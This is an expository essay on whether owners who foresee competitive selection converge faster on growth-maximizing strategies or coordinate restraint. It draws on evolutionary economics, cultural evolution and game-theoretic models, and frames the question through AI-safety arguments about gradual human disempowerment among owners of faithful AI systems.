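# Foresight Under Competition: Whether Owners Who See Selection Coming Converge Faster or Find a Way Out

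## Why does it matter whether owners can see competition coming?

Firms compete for customers, and states compete for territory and influence. In both cases, the fastest-growing competitors come to make up a larger share of the whole, and their methods become the usual ones. Natural selection works similarly, as the traits of individuals that leave more offspring spread through a population. Genes cannot anticipate this, but shopkeepers and governments often can. They may notice that a rival's methods are winning and adopt them before losing anything, refuse to adopt them, or propose to the rival that both hold back.

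Economists and historians have their own reasons to ask whether owners' ability to see competition coming changes its outcome. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have a newer reason, because even an AI system that faithfully does what its owner wants leaves that owner in competition with other owners.

### One owner, one faithful AI

Much AI safety research aims at *intent alignment*, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. The principal, or owner, is the person, firm or state whose goals an agent should serve, and the agent may be a human employee or a machine. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) illustrates the idea with a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what his boss wants. If he goes out to buy her apples because he wrongly believes she prefers them to oranges, he is still aligned, because he was trying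 to get her what she wanted. Learning more about her would make him a better assistant but no more aligned. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the same definition and contrasted it with a common example of misalignment, a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

Christiano deliberately kept his definition of alignment narrow. It covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing, but not working out what the right thing is. It also involves only one operator. If a second operator has an equally devoted assistant and wants the same market or strip of land, the two are still rivals, and the definition doesn't address what happens next.

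### Losing influence without a rogue AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a peer-reviewed version of their longer paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI improves, even if nobody builds a malicious AI and no machine ever seizes control. They reason that large institutions now serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without human labor and thought. AI that replaces that labor and thought would weaken both influences.

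David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and a co-author, made the political half of the argument in an interview published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours in January 2026. He argues that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three hundred years because they needed them, since freedom and private property produced the fastest growth. A state whose machines do the work has less to gain from educating or consulting its people. Citizens living on a public income would also have the time and motive for constant activism, which would make politics less stable. Duvenaud therefore expects states that still let their people participate meaningfully to be at a disadvantage against the others.

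The *growth-maximizing strategy* is the one that most increases a principal's resources or power relative to rivals, regardless of what else is lost. If that strategy includes replacing people, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues, decision-makers who resist will eventually lose their places to those who do not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states that do not put accumulating power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, and that this may threaten catastrophe even if the AI is aligned.

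An owner can lose ground to a competitor even if no one misbehaves. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and equally obedient AI systems. One reinvests whatever it can and grows by 7 percent a year. The other spends some of its income on things it cares about, such as wages for human staff it could do without, and grows by 5 percent. The reinvesting owner holds about 72 percent of their combined wealth after fifty years and about 87 percent after a hundred. By then the slower owner is some 130 times richer than at the start, so it is not worse off in any ordinary sense, but it has lost ground in whatever goes to the highest bidder or the stronger army, such as land, political influence and safety from attack. This calculation assumes that the gap in growth lasts a century, and much of the dispute is about whether it would. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a historical case from Millidge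 (2025), in which the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs despite owning so much.

Views of the argument differ widely. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Critch's personal judgment in 2024 that there was an additional 50 percent chance of humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, reported that some readers found the scenarios very unlikely, while others thought them likely and not necessarily undesirable. Duvenaud's biggest reason for hope is that faithful AI systems with good forecasts would warn their owners about gradual disempowerment. Whether the warning would help depends on what owners can do with it, which in turn depends on how competition changes a population.

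### Selection and switching

Suppose a street has ten shops. Eight close at six, two stay open until nine, and customers begin to prefer the late ones. A few years later, all ten shops are open until nine. This could happen in two quite different ways.

Shops on a street can come to stay open later in two ways. In the first, shops that close at six lose trade until they shut for good, and people who like working late take over the premises, without any owner having changed her mind. This is *selection*, in which a population changes because some members grow or survive while others shrink or disappear. In the second, the owners who used to close at six see what the shops across the street are doing, work out that later hours would earn them more, and change their hours before anyone goes out of business. This is *switching*, in which a population changes because members alter their own strategies.

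A passer-by who sees shops lit at eight in the evening cannot tell whether the owners who preferred to close early went out of business or switched to longer hours, but the difference affects what can happen afterward. Selection removes those owners, while switching leaves them in place, still wishing to be at home, and they might well sign an agreement to close at six. Switching is also faster, because an owner only has to notice and decide, whereas selection takes as long as a shop takes to fail.

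Writers on AI and competition often mention switching and selection without separating them. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, described a pattern in biological evolution, cultural change and business in which members of a population vary, some leave more copies than others, and the next population resembles the ones with the most copies. But a gene leaves copies through offspring, while a business practice leaves many of its copies because managers elsewhere imitate it and stay in business. Hendrycks expected companies to rely more on AI to stay competitive, which is switching, and the companies that use AI best to dominate the market, which is selection. Duvenaud combined the two in a sentence about the past, saying that a group with a bad enough culture would either adopt a more effective one or fall to a group that had it.

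*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two effects of competition. If some technologies speed up growth but are dangerous, the countries and companies most willing to take shortcuts on safety grow faster, so selection favors the least conscientious. Separately, the more conscientious may lower their standards to keep up. Someone who worries only about selection will look for ways to protect conscientious actors from ruin, which does little about those who survive by lowering their standards.

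### What a foresighted owner can do

An owner who sees selection coming has three options. The first is to switch early, for example by extending her hours before she loses any customers. She keeps the shop but gives up her evenings, perhaps only temporarily. Some researchers argue that an agent can copy the most competitive strategy now, whatever its goals, and use the gains to pursue those goals later. They call this claim strategy-stealing.

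She can also resist alone. This is a form of *restraint*, which means choosing less than the growth-maximizing strategy, and it leaves her exposed to the selection she foresaw. How exposed she is depends on local conditions. A shop with loyal customers and no rent to pay may keep closing at six for decades. Restraint counts as *opting out* when it lasts because competitive pressure does not undo it.

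Or she can persuade the other nine owners to close at six as well. AI developers are considering the same approach when they discuss pacing, which means slowing down together so that safety work can keep up. But if all ten shops close at six, people who finish work at seven can't shop there after work, a harm the owners may not feel. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a price war, which hurts the companies that fight it and mostly benefits their customers. Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end such a fight.

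Faithful AI could help with all three courses, especially the last, since it should help owners see what is coming and reach agreement. Duvenaud gave two reasons to doubt that this would be enough. First, coordination can fail even when everybody sees the danger. His examples are the approach of a world war and the slow growth of bureaucracy inside companies, which people repeatedly see happening and rarely prevent. Second, he doubted that governments and corporations would let ordinary people have AI that is fully on their side. A government has little reason to permit a system that helps citizens organize against it.

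### Faster convergence or a way out

One of two competing expectations is that foresight brings everyone to the growth-maximizing strategy sooner. Selection alone works only as slower competitors fail, whereas owners with foresight change strategy before then. They may even act before there is anything to respond to. Duvenaud described investors who come to expect better returns from machines than from educated people and so stop paying for education. Money would leave universities while graduates were still worth hiring, and the lack of investment would help make people less competitive. Bank runs follow the same pattern, as customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their savings and so cause the failure.

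The other expectation is that foresight lets competitors escape together. An owner who sees only her own next step will extend her hours. If she foresees that the whole street will end up working until nine for the same takings as before, she has a reason to talk to her neighbors, and owners, unlike genes, can make promises to one another.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) comes close to this second view when he criticizes Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that, in their account, feedback loops only make matters worse and societies slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies reflect on what is happening to them and organize. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, the Swing rioters broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and in 2023 screenwriters went on strike in part over AI. Jedlička adds that some of the most consequential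 disruption may come from people expecting very powerful AI, not only from the AI itself.

Jedlička's cases support the claim that people act on what they foresee, but they are weaker support for the idea that owners can escape competition. He grants that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. The people who broke the machines were also workers, whereas escaping competition requires rival owners to agree among themselves. In his bank run example, anticipation brings about what people fear. Duvenaud left open whether improved foresight and coordination or stronger competitive pressure would dominate in the long run.

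### Two games

The disagreement is partly about what kind of situation the owners are in. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has names for the two most relevant situations.

Suppose two bakeries on the same square are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both close, customers buy their bread on Saturday and both bakers get a day off. If only one opens, it takes trade from the other. If both open, they share the same weekly sales as before but lose their day off. Each baker does better by opening whatever the other does, because it can win trade from a closed rival or avoid losing trade to an open one. So both open, although both would have preferred that both stay closed. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the other player does, each gains by *defecting*, the game theorists' term for taking the option that benefits one player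 at the other's expense.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes a race in which each AI company has an interest in spending less on responsible development so that it can move faster. If they all do so, their relative positions are much the same as if none had, but their systems are riskier. Foresight about a rival is of little use to a player who faces such a choice only once, because a baker who correctly predicts that the other baker will close makes the same decision as one who correctly predicts that she will open.

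A small change to the bakers' preferences produces a different game. Suppose each baker values a free Sunday more than the extra customers she would win by opening alone, but less than the customers she would lose by closing alone. Many small shopkeepers care more about keeping their regulars than about gaining someone else's. Each baker now does best by matching what she expects her rival to do, which makes this a *coordination game*. Both closing is stable, and so is both opening. Two bakers who want Sundays off can still end up working every week because neither trusts the other to close. A believable promise to close could be enough to give both the day off, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a baker who believed the promise would still do better to open.

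It can be hard for an observer to tell which game people are playing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier choices and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose Unsafe. Appetite for risk alone did not explain the pattern. This is switching, because the same people changed their choices in response to a rival. The behavior fits a coordination game, in which players need to watch what the other side does. It fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma equally well, because each player can reward or punish what the other did last time.

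## Is it still evolution when changes are planned?

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether a theory of accidental genetic changes can also describe changes that people make on purpose, and scholars of human culture have had much the same argument. The answer affects how much an owner's plans can achieve. If selection causes most change, the winning methods will spread whatever anyone intended, but if planning causes most of it, change can move toward what owners want, which may not be growth.

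### Alchian's travelers and Penrose's reply

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists don't need to assume firms choose the most profitable course, as textbooks of the time did. He thought nobody facing an uncertain future can identify that course, but firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their reasoning. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago, each picking a road at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them foresighted although they were only lucky.

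Alchian also gave a business example. Suppose wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already use less labor for each unit of capital now have lower costs than their rivals and a better chance of surviving, so selection reduces the average firm's use of labor even though no firm has switched methods. Alchian warned economists not to interpret such a result as adaptation.

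Alchian noted that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. He did not apply this to shared restraint, but his point is consistent with it. Ten shops that all close at six can survive as easily as ten that close at nine, provided no newcomer stays open later.

Alchian did not deny that people plan. The second half of his paper adds imitation and trial and error, though he doubted that trial and error would lead a firm to the best course. The firm is like a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb the rock it is on but may have to come down before it can reach the top of the mound. If conditions keep changing, a firm cannot compare today's result with yesterday's, so it survives or fails without learning much from its trials.

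The economist Edith Penrose replied in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common, and that this one omits the fact that people run firms for reasons. Calling an innovation an attempt to make money explains a good deal more than calling it a chance mutation, which leaves it unexplained. She added that firms may try to adapt their surroundings to themselves. In the example of the stranded travelers, this would mean persuading someone to build a gas station.

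In *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, Levallois notes that Penrose also complained, on political grounds, that talk of natural laws makes the growth of firms look inevitable and distracts people from ethics and public policy. The same complaint applies to anyone who treats the outcome of a race between companies or states as settled in advance. Levallois reports that Penrose became much friendlier to evolutionary thinking in economics late in life.

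Alchian's and Penrose's positions are closer than they look. Alchian wrote that how common a practice becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. Penrose's objection concerns the first chance. Alchian's example of the travelers shows that a market can produce order without foresight, but it does not explain where the roads came from.

### Routines that firms can rewrite

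Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the founding book of modern evolutionary economics, includes both selection and deliberate change. Its firms run on *routines*, a firm's regular ways of setting prices, hiring people, scheduling production or deciding how much to spend on research. Routines persist from year to year and play the part of genes. Profitable firms expand, so their routines come to govern more of the industry. Firms also *search* for better routines, for instance by doing research or studying other firms. In the book's models, a firm leaves its routines alone when it is doing well enough and searches when its profits are poor.

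Nelson and Winter called their theory "unabashedly Lamarckian," after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes they acquire during life. In the textbook example, a giraffe stretches its neck to reach high leaves and its young are born with longer necks. Similarly, a firm that learns a better routine keeps it and can install it in every new branch. Nelson and Winter also used the label because, in their theory, new variation appears when a firm is in trouble and needs it.

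### What "blind" means

Variation is *blind* when a change is no more likely to arise because selection would favor it. Blind changes can have causes, and some are much more common than others. They can also be deliberate. A baker who replaces rye bread with a cake she expects to sell has a plan, but if her expectations are no more accurate than a coin toss, her changes are as blind as genetic mutations. *Directed variation* is deliberate variation that is more likely than chance to succeed.

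*Foresight in cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2007) describes an experiment that biologists used to establish that mutation is blind. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many colonies of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus. The number of survivors varied between colonies, as expected if resistance had arisen by chance before the exposure, because a colony in which the mutation came early would have had time to produce many resistant descendants. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to develop resistance, every colony should have contained about the same number of survivors.

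Later experiments complicated this. Starving *E. coli* bacteria activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so variation does increase when they need it. But harmful and useless mutations increase too, and each mutation is no more likely to help than before. The same distinction applies to Nelson and Winter's struggling firms. A firm that searches harder when its profits fall produces more variation, but the variation is directed only if the firm picks its experiments better than chance would.

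In *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge depends on blind variation. It needs a way of producing variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a way of keeping the ones selected. Someone thinking through a problem makes trials in her head and throws out the bad ones, which takes less effort than making them in the world. Campbell accepted that people have shortcuts, such as seeing a wall instead of finding it by walking into it. But he argued that these shortcuts came from earlier rounds of blind variation and selection, and that anyone going beyond what is already known must again make blind trials.

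On this view, foresight is knowledge of past results. A shopkeeper can predict that late opening will pay because other shops have tried it, and her prediction holds as long as customers behave as they did then. Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, reaches a related conclusion from neuroscience. He places ways of changing on a scale from blind to sighted, according to how much information the changing thing has about what will succeed. Fully sighted change, he argues, is possible only where the problem is already known.

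### Inventing, copying and growing

Most researchers on cultural evolution accept that people sometimes steer it, and they have tried to measure how much the steering contributes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), distinguished two processes that the word "learning" covers. In *guided variation*, people improve a practice by their own efforts and others then copy the improved version unselectively. In *biased transmission*, learners prefer practices that seem to work, or those of the majority or of successful people, as when firms copy successful rivals. Both are forms of switching. Confusingly, some researchers call biased transmission "cultural selection."

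An equation that George Price published in the 1970s shows how selection and switching add up. If *z* is a trait and *w* is the number of successors each member leaves, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average number of successors. The first term, the covariance, measures whether members with more of the trait leave more successors. The second measures how far the successors differ from the members they came from.

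Of the ten shops in the earlier example, eight close at six and two at nine, for an average closing time of 6.6. Over a few years each late shop opens a second branch, and three of the early owners decide to stay open until nine. There are now twelve shops, seven of them late, and the average is 7.75. The growth of the late shops accounts for 0.4 of the 1.15-hour rise, and the three owners' decisions account for 0.75.

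The split depends on which shops count as successors of which. If the three owners copied the late shops, a cultural evolutionist may count their shops as successors of the ones they copied. The whole 1.15 then falls in the first term and looks like selection, although the same people still run the same shops. Some of the dispute over whether culture is "Darwinian" is about this choice. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, adds that the second term can also include changes in the environment, which is one reason he preferred to compare the processes in a simulation.

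Each simulated individual had a trait between 0 and 100, starting near 10. At each step, new individuals each copied someone from the previous step. With some probability they copied whoever had the highest value, and otherwise they copied at random. Each copy was slightly altered, either in a random direction or with a tendency upward. Copying the highest value and changes that tended upward each brought the population to the top on their own. We therefore can't tell which process spread a practice just from seeing that it has spread everywhere.

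Population size did distinguish copying the best from upward-tending changes. Copying the best worked faster in larger populations. If everyone copies the best and the alterations are random with a standard deviation of one, the best value rises by about 1.5 a step among ten individuals and about 3.2 among a thousand, because the largest of many random alterations tends to be larger than the largest of a few. Upward-tending changes raise the average by the same amount per step in a group of any size. Firms in an industry of four have few others to copy, so their own attempts at improvement should matter relatively more.

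Mesoudi set up this model so that both processes pushed toward 100, but owners' changes may push elsewhere. If shopkeepers keep adjusting their hours to suit their families while the market rewards longer hours, the processes oppose each other and the result depends on their relative strength.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber and his collaborators think the role of selection is overstated. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, describes their view that people transform ideas as they acquire them. Someone retelling a story rebuilds it from what she remembers and finds interesting. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* contrasts this with biology, where transmission mostly preserves what it transmits. If many people transform an idea in similar ways, the versions converge on a common type, or *attractor*, even if nobody favors one version over another. The causes need not be psychological.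 *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* points out that Sperber included ecological ones from the beginning.

Mesoudi's examples of work in this tradition include bloodletting, which healers in many societies adopted although it did most patients no good. Populations can evidently converge on a practice because it appeals to people, so convergence among firms or states does not by itself show that they have found the growth-maximizing strategy. Mesoudi concluded that selective copying and transformation operate together, in proportions that differ between parts of culture.

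### How far people can see

Critics of evolutionary theories of culture often argue that culture does not evolve because, unlike evolution, it is not blind. In *Foresight in cultural evolution*, Mesoudi replied that they confuse foresight with clairvoyance. A clairvoyant would produce only successes, with no failures for selection to remove. Suppose instead that a baker has ten ideas, one of which would make money, and she picks that one three times in ten. The variation she introduces is directed, because she does three times better than chance. But she still fails seven times in ten, and customers still decide which ideas last.

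Mesoudi's evidence that human foresight is closer to the baker's than to the clairvoyant's comes mostly from invention. Thomas Edison meant his phonograph for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Accident played a part in the discovery of X-rays, penicillin and Teflon. In psychological experiments, people routinely underestimate how long their tasks will take. Edison's notebooks show some method, such as pursuing several lines at once and reusing components, but Mesoudi sees these habits as rules of thumb that Edison learned from past success. Such rules raise the odds of a good result without identifying it in advance.

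He admitted that historians may pick the cases that suit them, and that his opponents also rely on anecdotes. The cases also concern novelties, which are the hardest things to foresee. An owner who sees the shop across the street fill up after it starts opening late needs far less foresight than Edison did. So people can have a poor record as inventors and still be quick to adopt a method that has already worked for a rival.

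By 2021 Mesoudi had conceded more to the critics. In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive?*, he argued that an evolutionary theory of culture is compatible with directed variation, but he rejected the claim, common among his colleagues, that cultural variation is blind. He thought people direct it in several ways, and that researchers should study where the direction comes from.

### The quarrel over a word

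Writers have used "Lamarckian" loosely for any evolution in which people pass on what they have learned, and even more loosely for any in which people act on purpose. Hodgson and Knudsen think the term is misleading. In *Dismantling Lamarckism*, they list Friedrich Hayek, Herbert Simon, Nelson and Winter, and Boyd and Richerson among those who have applied it to society.

In biology, inheritance is Lamarckian only if a change in the body (the *phenotype*) alters the hereditary material (the *genotype*), which then carries the change to the next generation. Anyone who applies the term to business must therefore say what a firm's genotype is. If it is the firm's routines, a manager who rewrites a routine changes the genotype directly, not through a change in the phenotype. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that routines adapt during a firm's lifetime, but they conclude that the Lamarckian label does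 not readily fit, whereas "Darwinian" raises no such problem.

Defenders of Darwinian theory add that animals acquire scars and bad habits as well as skills. If offspring inherit whatever their parents acquired, we still need to explain why the useful traits prevail, and selection is the obvious explanation. Dietrich instead reclassifies Lamarckian evolution as a kind of learning.

*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that "Darwinian" can be defined widely enough to fit almost any cultural case, so the only question is whether the word is useful. For competing owners, the loose sense of "Lamarckian" is the useful one, because it means that a firm or state can change its strategy during its lifetime and pass on the new one. How much it gains depends on its circumstances, and two computer simulations suggest which ones matter.

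### When planning helps

The computer scientists Takahiro Sasaki and Mario Tokoro compared Darwinian and Lamarckian inheritance in their 1999 paper, *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance of Acquired Characters*. They used a population of small neural networks that had to tell food from poison. Each network learned during its life by adjusting the strengths of its connections, and the more successful networks left more offspring. In a Darwinian population, offspring inherited the connection strengths their parents were born with, while in a Lamarckian one they inherited the strengths their parents had after learning. Sasaki and Tokoro also tried rates of inheritance between these two.

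When the rule separating food from poison stayed the same, Lamarckian inheritance was far more effective than Darwinian inheritance, because each generation started from what the last had learned. When the rule kept changing, populations that inherited less of their parents' learning coped better, and the purely Darwinian population, which inherited none of it, did best. Offspring that inherit an outdated rule must unlearn it before they can learn the new one. Selection in the Darwinian population instead favored networks that were good at learning.

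The networks learned from feedback rather than by planning, so the result is more about passing on lessons than about foresight. It still suggests that a firm gains from building its conclusions into its routines when its market is steady, and from keeping those conclusions easy to revise when the market is changing.

Giovanni Gavetti and Daniel Levinthal studied foresight directly in *Looking Forward and Looking Backward* (2000). Their simulated firms searched a landscape in which each location represents a combination of choices, such as prices, staffing and opening hours, and height represents performance. The landscape is *rugged*, with many separate peaks, when the value of one choice depends on the others. A firm that changes one thing at a time and keeps only the improvements will stop on the nearest peak, even if another is higher.

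Forward-looking firms began with a simplified map that covered only some of the choices. The map showed, for each combination of those choices, the average performance of all the full combinations consistent with it. A firm picked the combination that looked most promising on its map and worked out the remaining choices by trial and error. Even these crude maps helped a great deal, because firms began their trial and error in a good region. Firms could also adopt a new map that covered different choices. This sometimes led to better combinations, but the firm could lose what it had learned by experience under the old map, which might cancel the gain.

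In this model, planning works best as a way of choosing where to experiment, and it helps most where step-by-step improvement would leave a firm stuck. The firms' maps left out detail but were right on average. A firm with a systematically wrong map would have made the same careful improvements in a bad region.

Neither simulation requires its agents to predict other agents who are also planning. Mesoudi describes this as demanding, because a planner has to imagine how other people will react to her move, how she will react to them, and how they will adjust because they expect her reaction. Competitors with similar maps may also head for the same spot, which may be worth less by the time they arrive than the map showed.

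## Does looking ahead make rivals converge faster?

A baker deciding whether to open on Sundays has to consider what the other bakers will do. Mathematicians and economists have written equations for populations in which everyone's results depend on everyone else's choices. One well-known equation treats all change as selection, and another treats it all as people switching strategies. Comparing them shows that switching can be much faster. Neither includes foresight, which economists added around 1990. They found that it can change which strategy rivals converge on, as well as how long they take.

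### An equation for each kind of change

Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the equation for selection, which researchers now call *replicator dynamics*. If *x*ᵢ is the share of a population using strategy *i*, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)

The left side is how fast the strategy's share changes. On the right, *f*ᵢ is the strategy's payoff against the current mix of strategies, and *f̄* is the average payoff in the population. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. In biology the payoff is offspring. For firms or states it can be the growth rate of their resources, with *x*ᵢ as the share of all resources held by owners who use strategy *i*. The equation then follows from arithmetic, because owners whose resources grow faster than average end up with a larger share.

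Gilboa and Matsui (1991), in *Social Stability and Equilibrium*, described switching with a different equation, which became known as *best-response dynamics*:

d*x*/d*t* = *α*(*h* − *x*)

Here *x* lists the share of owners using each strategy, and *h* is what that list would be if everyone used the best response, the strategy that has the highest payoff against what others are doing now. Owners reconsider at rate *α*. If 60 percent of owners already use the best response and *α* is 0.2 a year, the other 40 percent are switching to it at a rate of 8 percentage points a year.

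Gilboa and Matsui assumed a crowd so large that each member can ignore her own effect on it and need not fear retaliation. Its members are "myopic," meaning that they switch in response to what others are doing today, without anticipating what others will do next. They may also slightly misjudge what others are doing, since nobody can observe a whole society's behavior exactly.

### Seventeen years or three

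Suppose that owners who follow the growth-maximizing strategy hold 10 percent of all resources and grow by 20 percent a year, while restrained owners hold the other 90 percent and grow by 5 percent. If nobody changes strategy, the growth-maximizers' 10 units become 12 after a year and the restrained owners' 90 become 94.5, so the growth-maximizers' share rises from 10 to 11.3 percent. The ratio of their resources to the restrained owners' starts at 1/9 and grows by a factor of 1.2/1.05, or about 1.14, each year, so they hold half of all resources after about 16.5 years.

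If both groups grew at the same rate but 20 percent of the remaining restrained owners switched to maximizing growth each year, the restrained share would fall from 90 percent to 72, then 57.6, then 46.1, and the growth-maximizers would pass half in year 3. Adding the growth difference back raises their share at the end of that year only from 54 to 59 percent.

Selection is slow at the beginning because few owners are growing fast, and slow at the end because the average has nearly caught up with the leaders. In this example the growth-maximizers need 51 years to reach 99 percent by selection and 21 by switching. Selection also can't introduce a strategy nobody uses, because the equation multiplies everything by the strategy's current share, which is zero. People can switch to a strategy nobody has tried if they can work out that it would be profitable.

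Selection and best-response switching differ most in speed when the strategies pay nearly the same. If the growth-maximizers grew by 6 percent a year instead of 20, selection would need 232 years to bring them to half. Best-response switching would still take three years, because an owner switches completely once she knows which strategy is best, however small the gain.

That is partly an artifact of the model. Real owners may overlook an advantage of one percentage point or decide that changing isn't worth the trouble. The 20 percent annual switching rate is also an assumption. If only 3.5 percent of the remaining restrained owners switched each year, switching would take about as long as selection does in the original example, and at 2 percent it would take until year 30. Switching is faster than selection only if owners notice the advantage and act fairly quickly.

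The example also assumes that owners want what selection rewards. An owner who restrains herself because she would rather pay her staff well than grow may already be using her best response, and so have no reason to switch, however clearly she sees the others growing. If every restrained owner were like her, the growth-maximizers would still pass half, but in year 17.

Foresight adds little when owners care only about growth. For them the growth-maximizing strategy is *dominant*, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others do, as opening on Sundays was for the bakers in the prisoner's dilemma. A correct forecast can speed up convergence only by leading an owner to reconsider sooner, which raises *α* in the equation.

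Faster adjustment also does not always make a population settle. Taylor and Jonker studied *evolutionarily stable* mixes of strategies, which a small group of newcomers cannot upset. They showed that, under mild conditions, a population that changes continuously returns to such a mix if it starts nearby, but one that changes in steps, one generation at a time, may overshoot and miss it. Shops could overshoot in a similar way if they all read the same report on last year's sales in January and changed their hours in February.

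### When the best choice depends on trust

Foresight matters more when no strategy is dominant. In a game with the same structure as the one between the bakers who valued a free Sunday, two owners meet, and each can restrain herself or race. The first owner's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **She restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **She races** | 3 | 2 |

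If both owners restrain, each gets 4, the best result in the game, and if both race, each gets 2. In both cases, neither can gain by changing her choice alone, so both outcomes are stable.

Suppose she thinks the other owner will restrain with probability *p*. Restraint then gives her 4*p* on average, and racing gives her 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if *p* is more than two thirds. If she has no idea what to expect and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, she gets 2 on average from restraint and 2.5 from racing. Game theorists call both owners racing the *risk-dominant* outcome because racing has the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to do either.

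Selection and myopic switching both lead to universal restraint if more than two thirds of owners restrain at the start, and to universal racing if fewer do. At 70 percent, for example, restraint has a payoff of 2.8 and racing 2.7, while at 60 percent racing has the higher payoff. The two processes differ in speed, especially near two thirds, where the payoffs are almost equal and selection is very slow.

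Random mistakes favor racing. If every owner is restrained, a little over a third of them would have to race by mistake at about the same time to tip the population into racing, whereas tipping it from universal racing back to restraint would take simultaneous mistakes by more than two thirds. The shift back to restraint is far less likely, so a population that occasionally errs spends most of its time racing. Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, established results of this kind for two-player coordination games in 1993.

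Carlsson and van Damme found in the same year that a similar effect occurs when each player sees the payoffs with a small error. An owner whose information shows that racing pays best whatever her rival does will race. An owner whose information is slightly more favorable to restraint must allow that her rival may have seen the worse figures, so she races too. The same reasoning extends to owners whose information is increasingly favorable to restraint, up to the point where neither strategy is risk-dominant. As *Playing it Safe* (2023) summarizes the result, when the errors become vanishingly small, only the risk-dominant choice survives this reasoning.

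Caution doesn't lead owners to restraint either. Racing yields 2 or 3, while restraint yields 0 or 4, so more risk-averse owners find racing even more attractive. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) examines populations of learners who sometimes make mistakes, in games where one outcome has a higher payoff and the other is safer in the worst case. Large populations settle on the safer outcome if their members' appetite for risk is below some threshold, and on the higher-payoff outcome if it is above. In the game here, risk-neutral owners fall below the threshold, so only owners with a definite appetite for risk would end up restraining themselves.

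### Expectations that fulfill themselves

The owners discussed so far do not look ahead. *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection* (Matsui and Matsuyama, 1991; journal version 1995) replaces myopic players with rational ones who care about their payoffs over time. Players in a large population meet at random, and each must keep her strategy for a while before she can change it. When she gets the chance, she chooses the strategy that will give her the highest payoff until her next chance. Her best choice depends on what the others will do in the meantime, and they are making the same calculation.

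Oyama, Takahashi and Hofbauer (2008), in *Monotone methods for equilibrium selection under perfect foresight dynamics*, set out the mathematics. Chances to change arrive at random, on average once per unit of time. If *u*(*s*) is what a strategy will pay at time *s* from now, the value of choosing it now is

*V* = (1 + *θ*) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(1+*θ*)*s*) *u*(*s*) d*s*

This is a weighted average of future payoffs. Later payoffs count for less because she may have changed strategy by then and because she prefers to be paid sooner. The *friction*, *θ*, is her discount rate multiplied by the average length of a commitment. If she discounts the future by 10 percent a year, her friction is 0.1 when she commits for a year at a time and 2 when she builds factories that commit her for twenty years. On a *perfect-foresight path*, everyone expects the same future and chooses the best strategy given that future,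 and their choices bring it about.

Suppose every owner is restraining herself, and then everyone comes to believe that each owner will race at her next opportunity. If they are right, the share of owners restraining themselves will fall gradually as those opportunities arrive. Using the weights in the formula, an owner who decides now can expect an average of (1 + *θ*)/(2 + *θ*) of the others to be restraining themselves. With one-year commitments this is 52 percent, less than the two thirds that make restraint worthwhile. So she races, even though every rival is still restraining herself and racing pays her only 3 at that moment, while restraint would pay 4. Later owners have even more reason to race, because fewer of their rivals are restraining themselves, so the belief comes true.

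With twenty-year commitments, the same calculation gives 75 percent, so she keeps to restraint and the belief turns out to be false. The dividing line is a friction of 1, which at a 10 percent discount rate means commitments lasting ten years on average.

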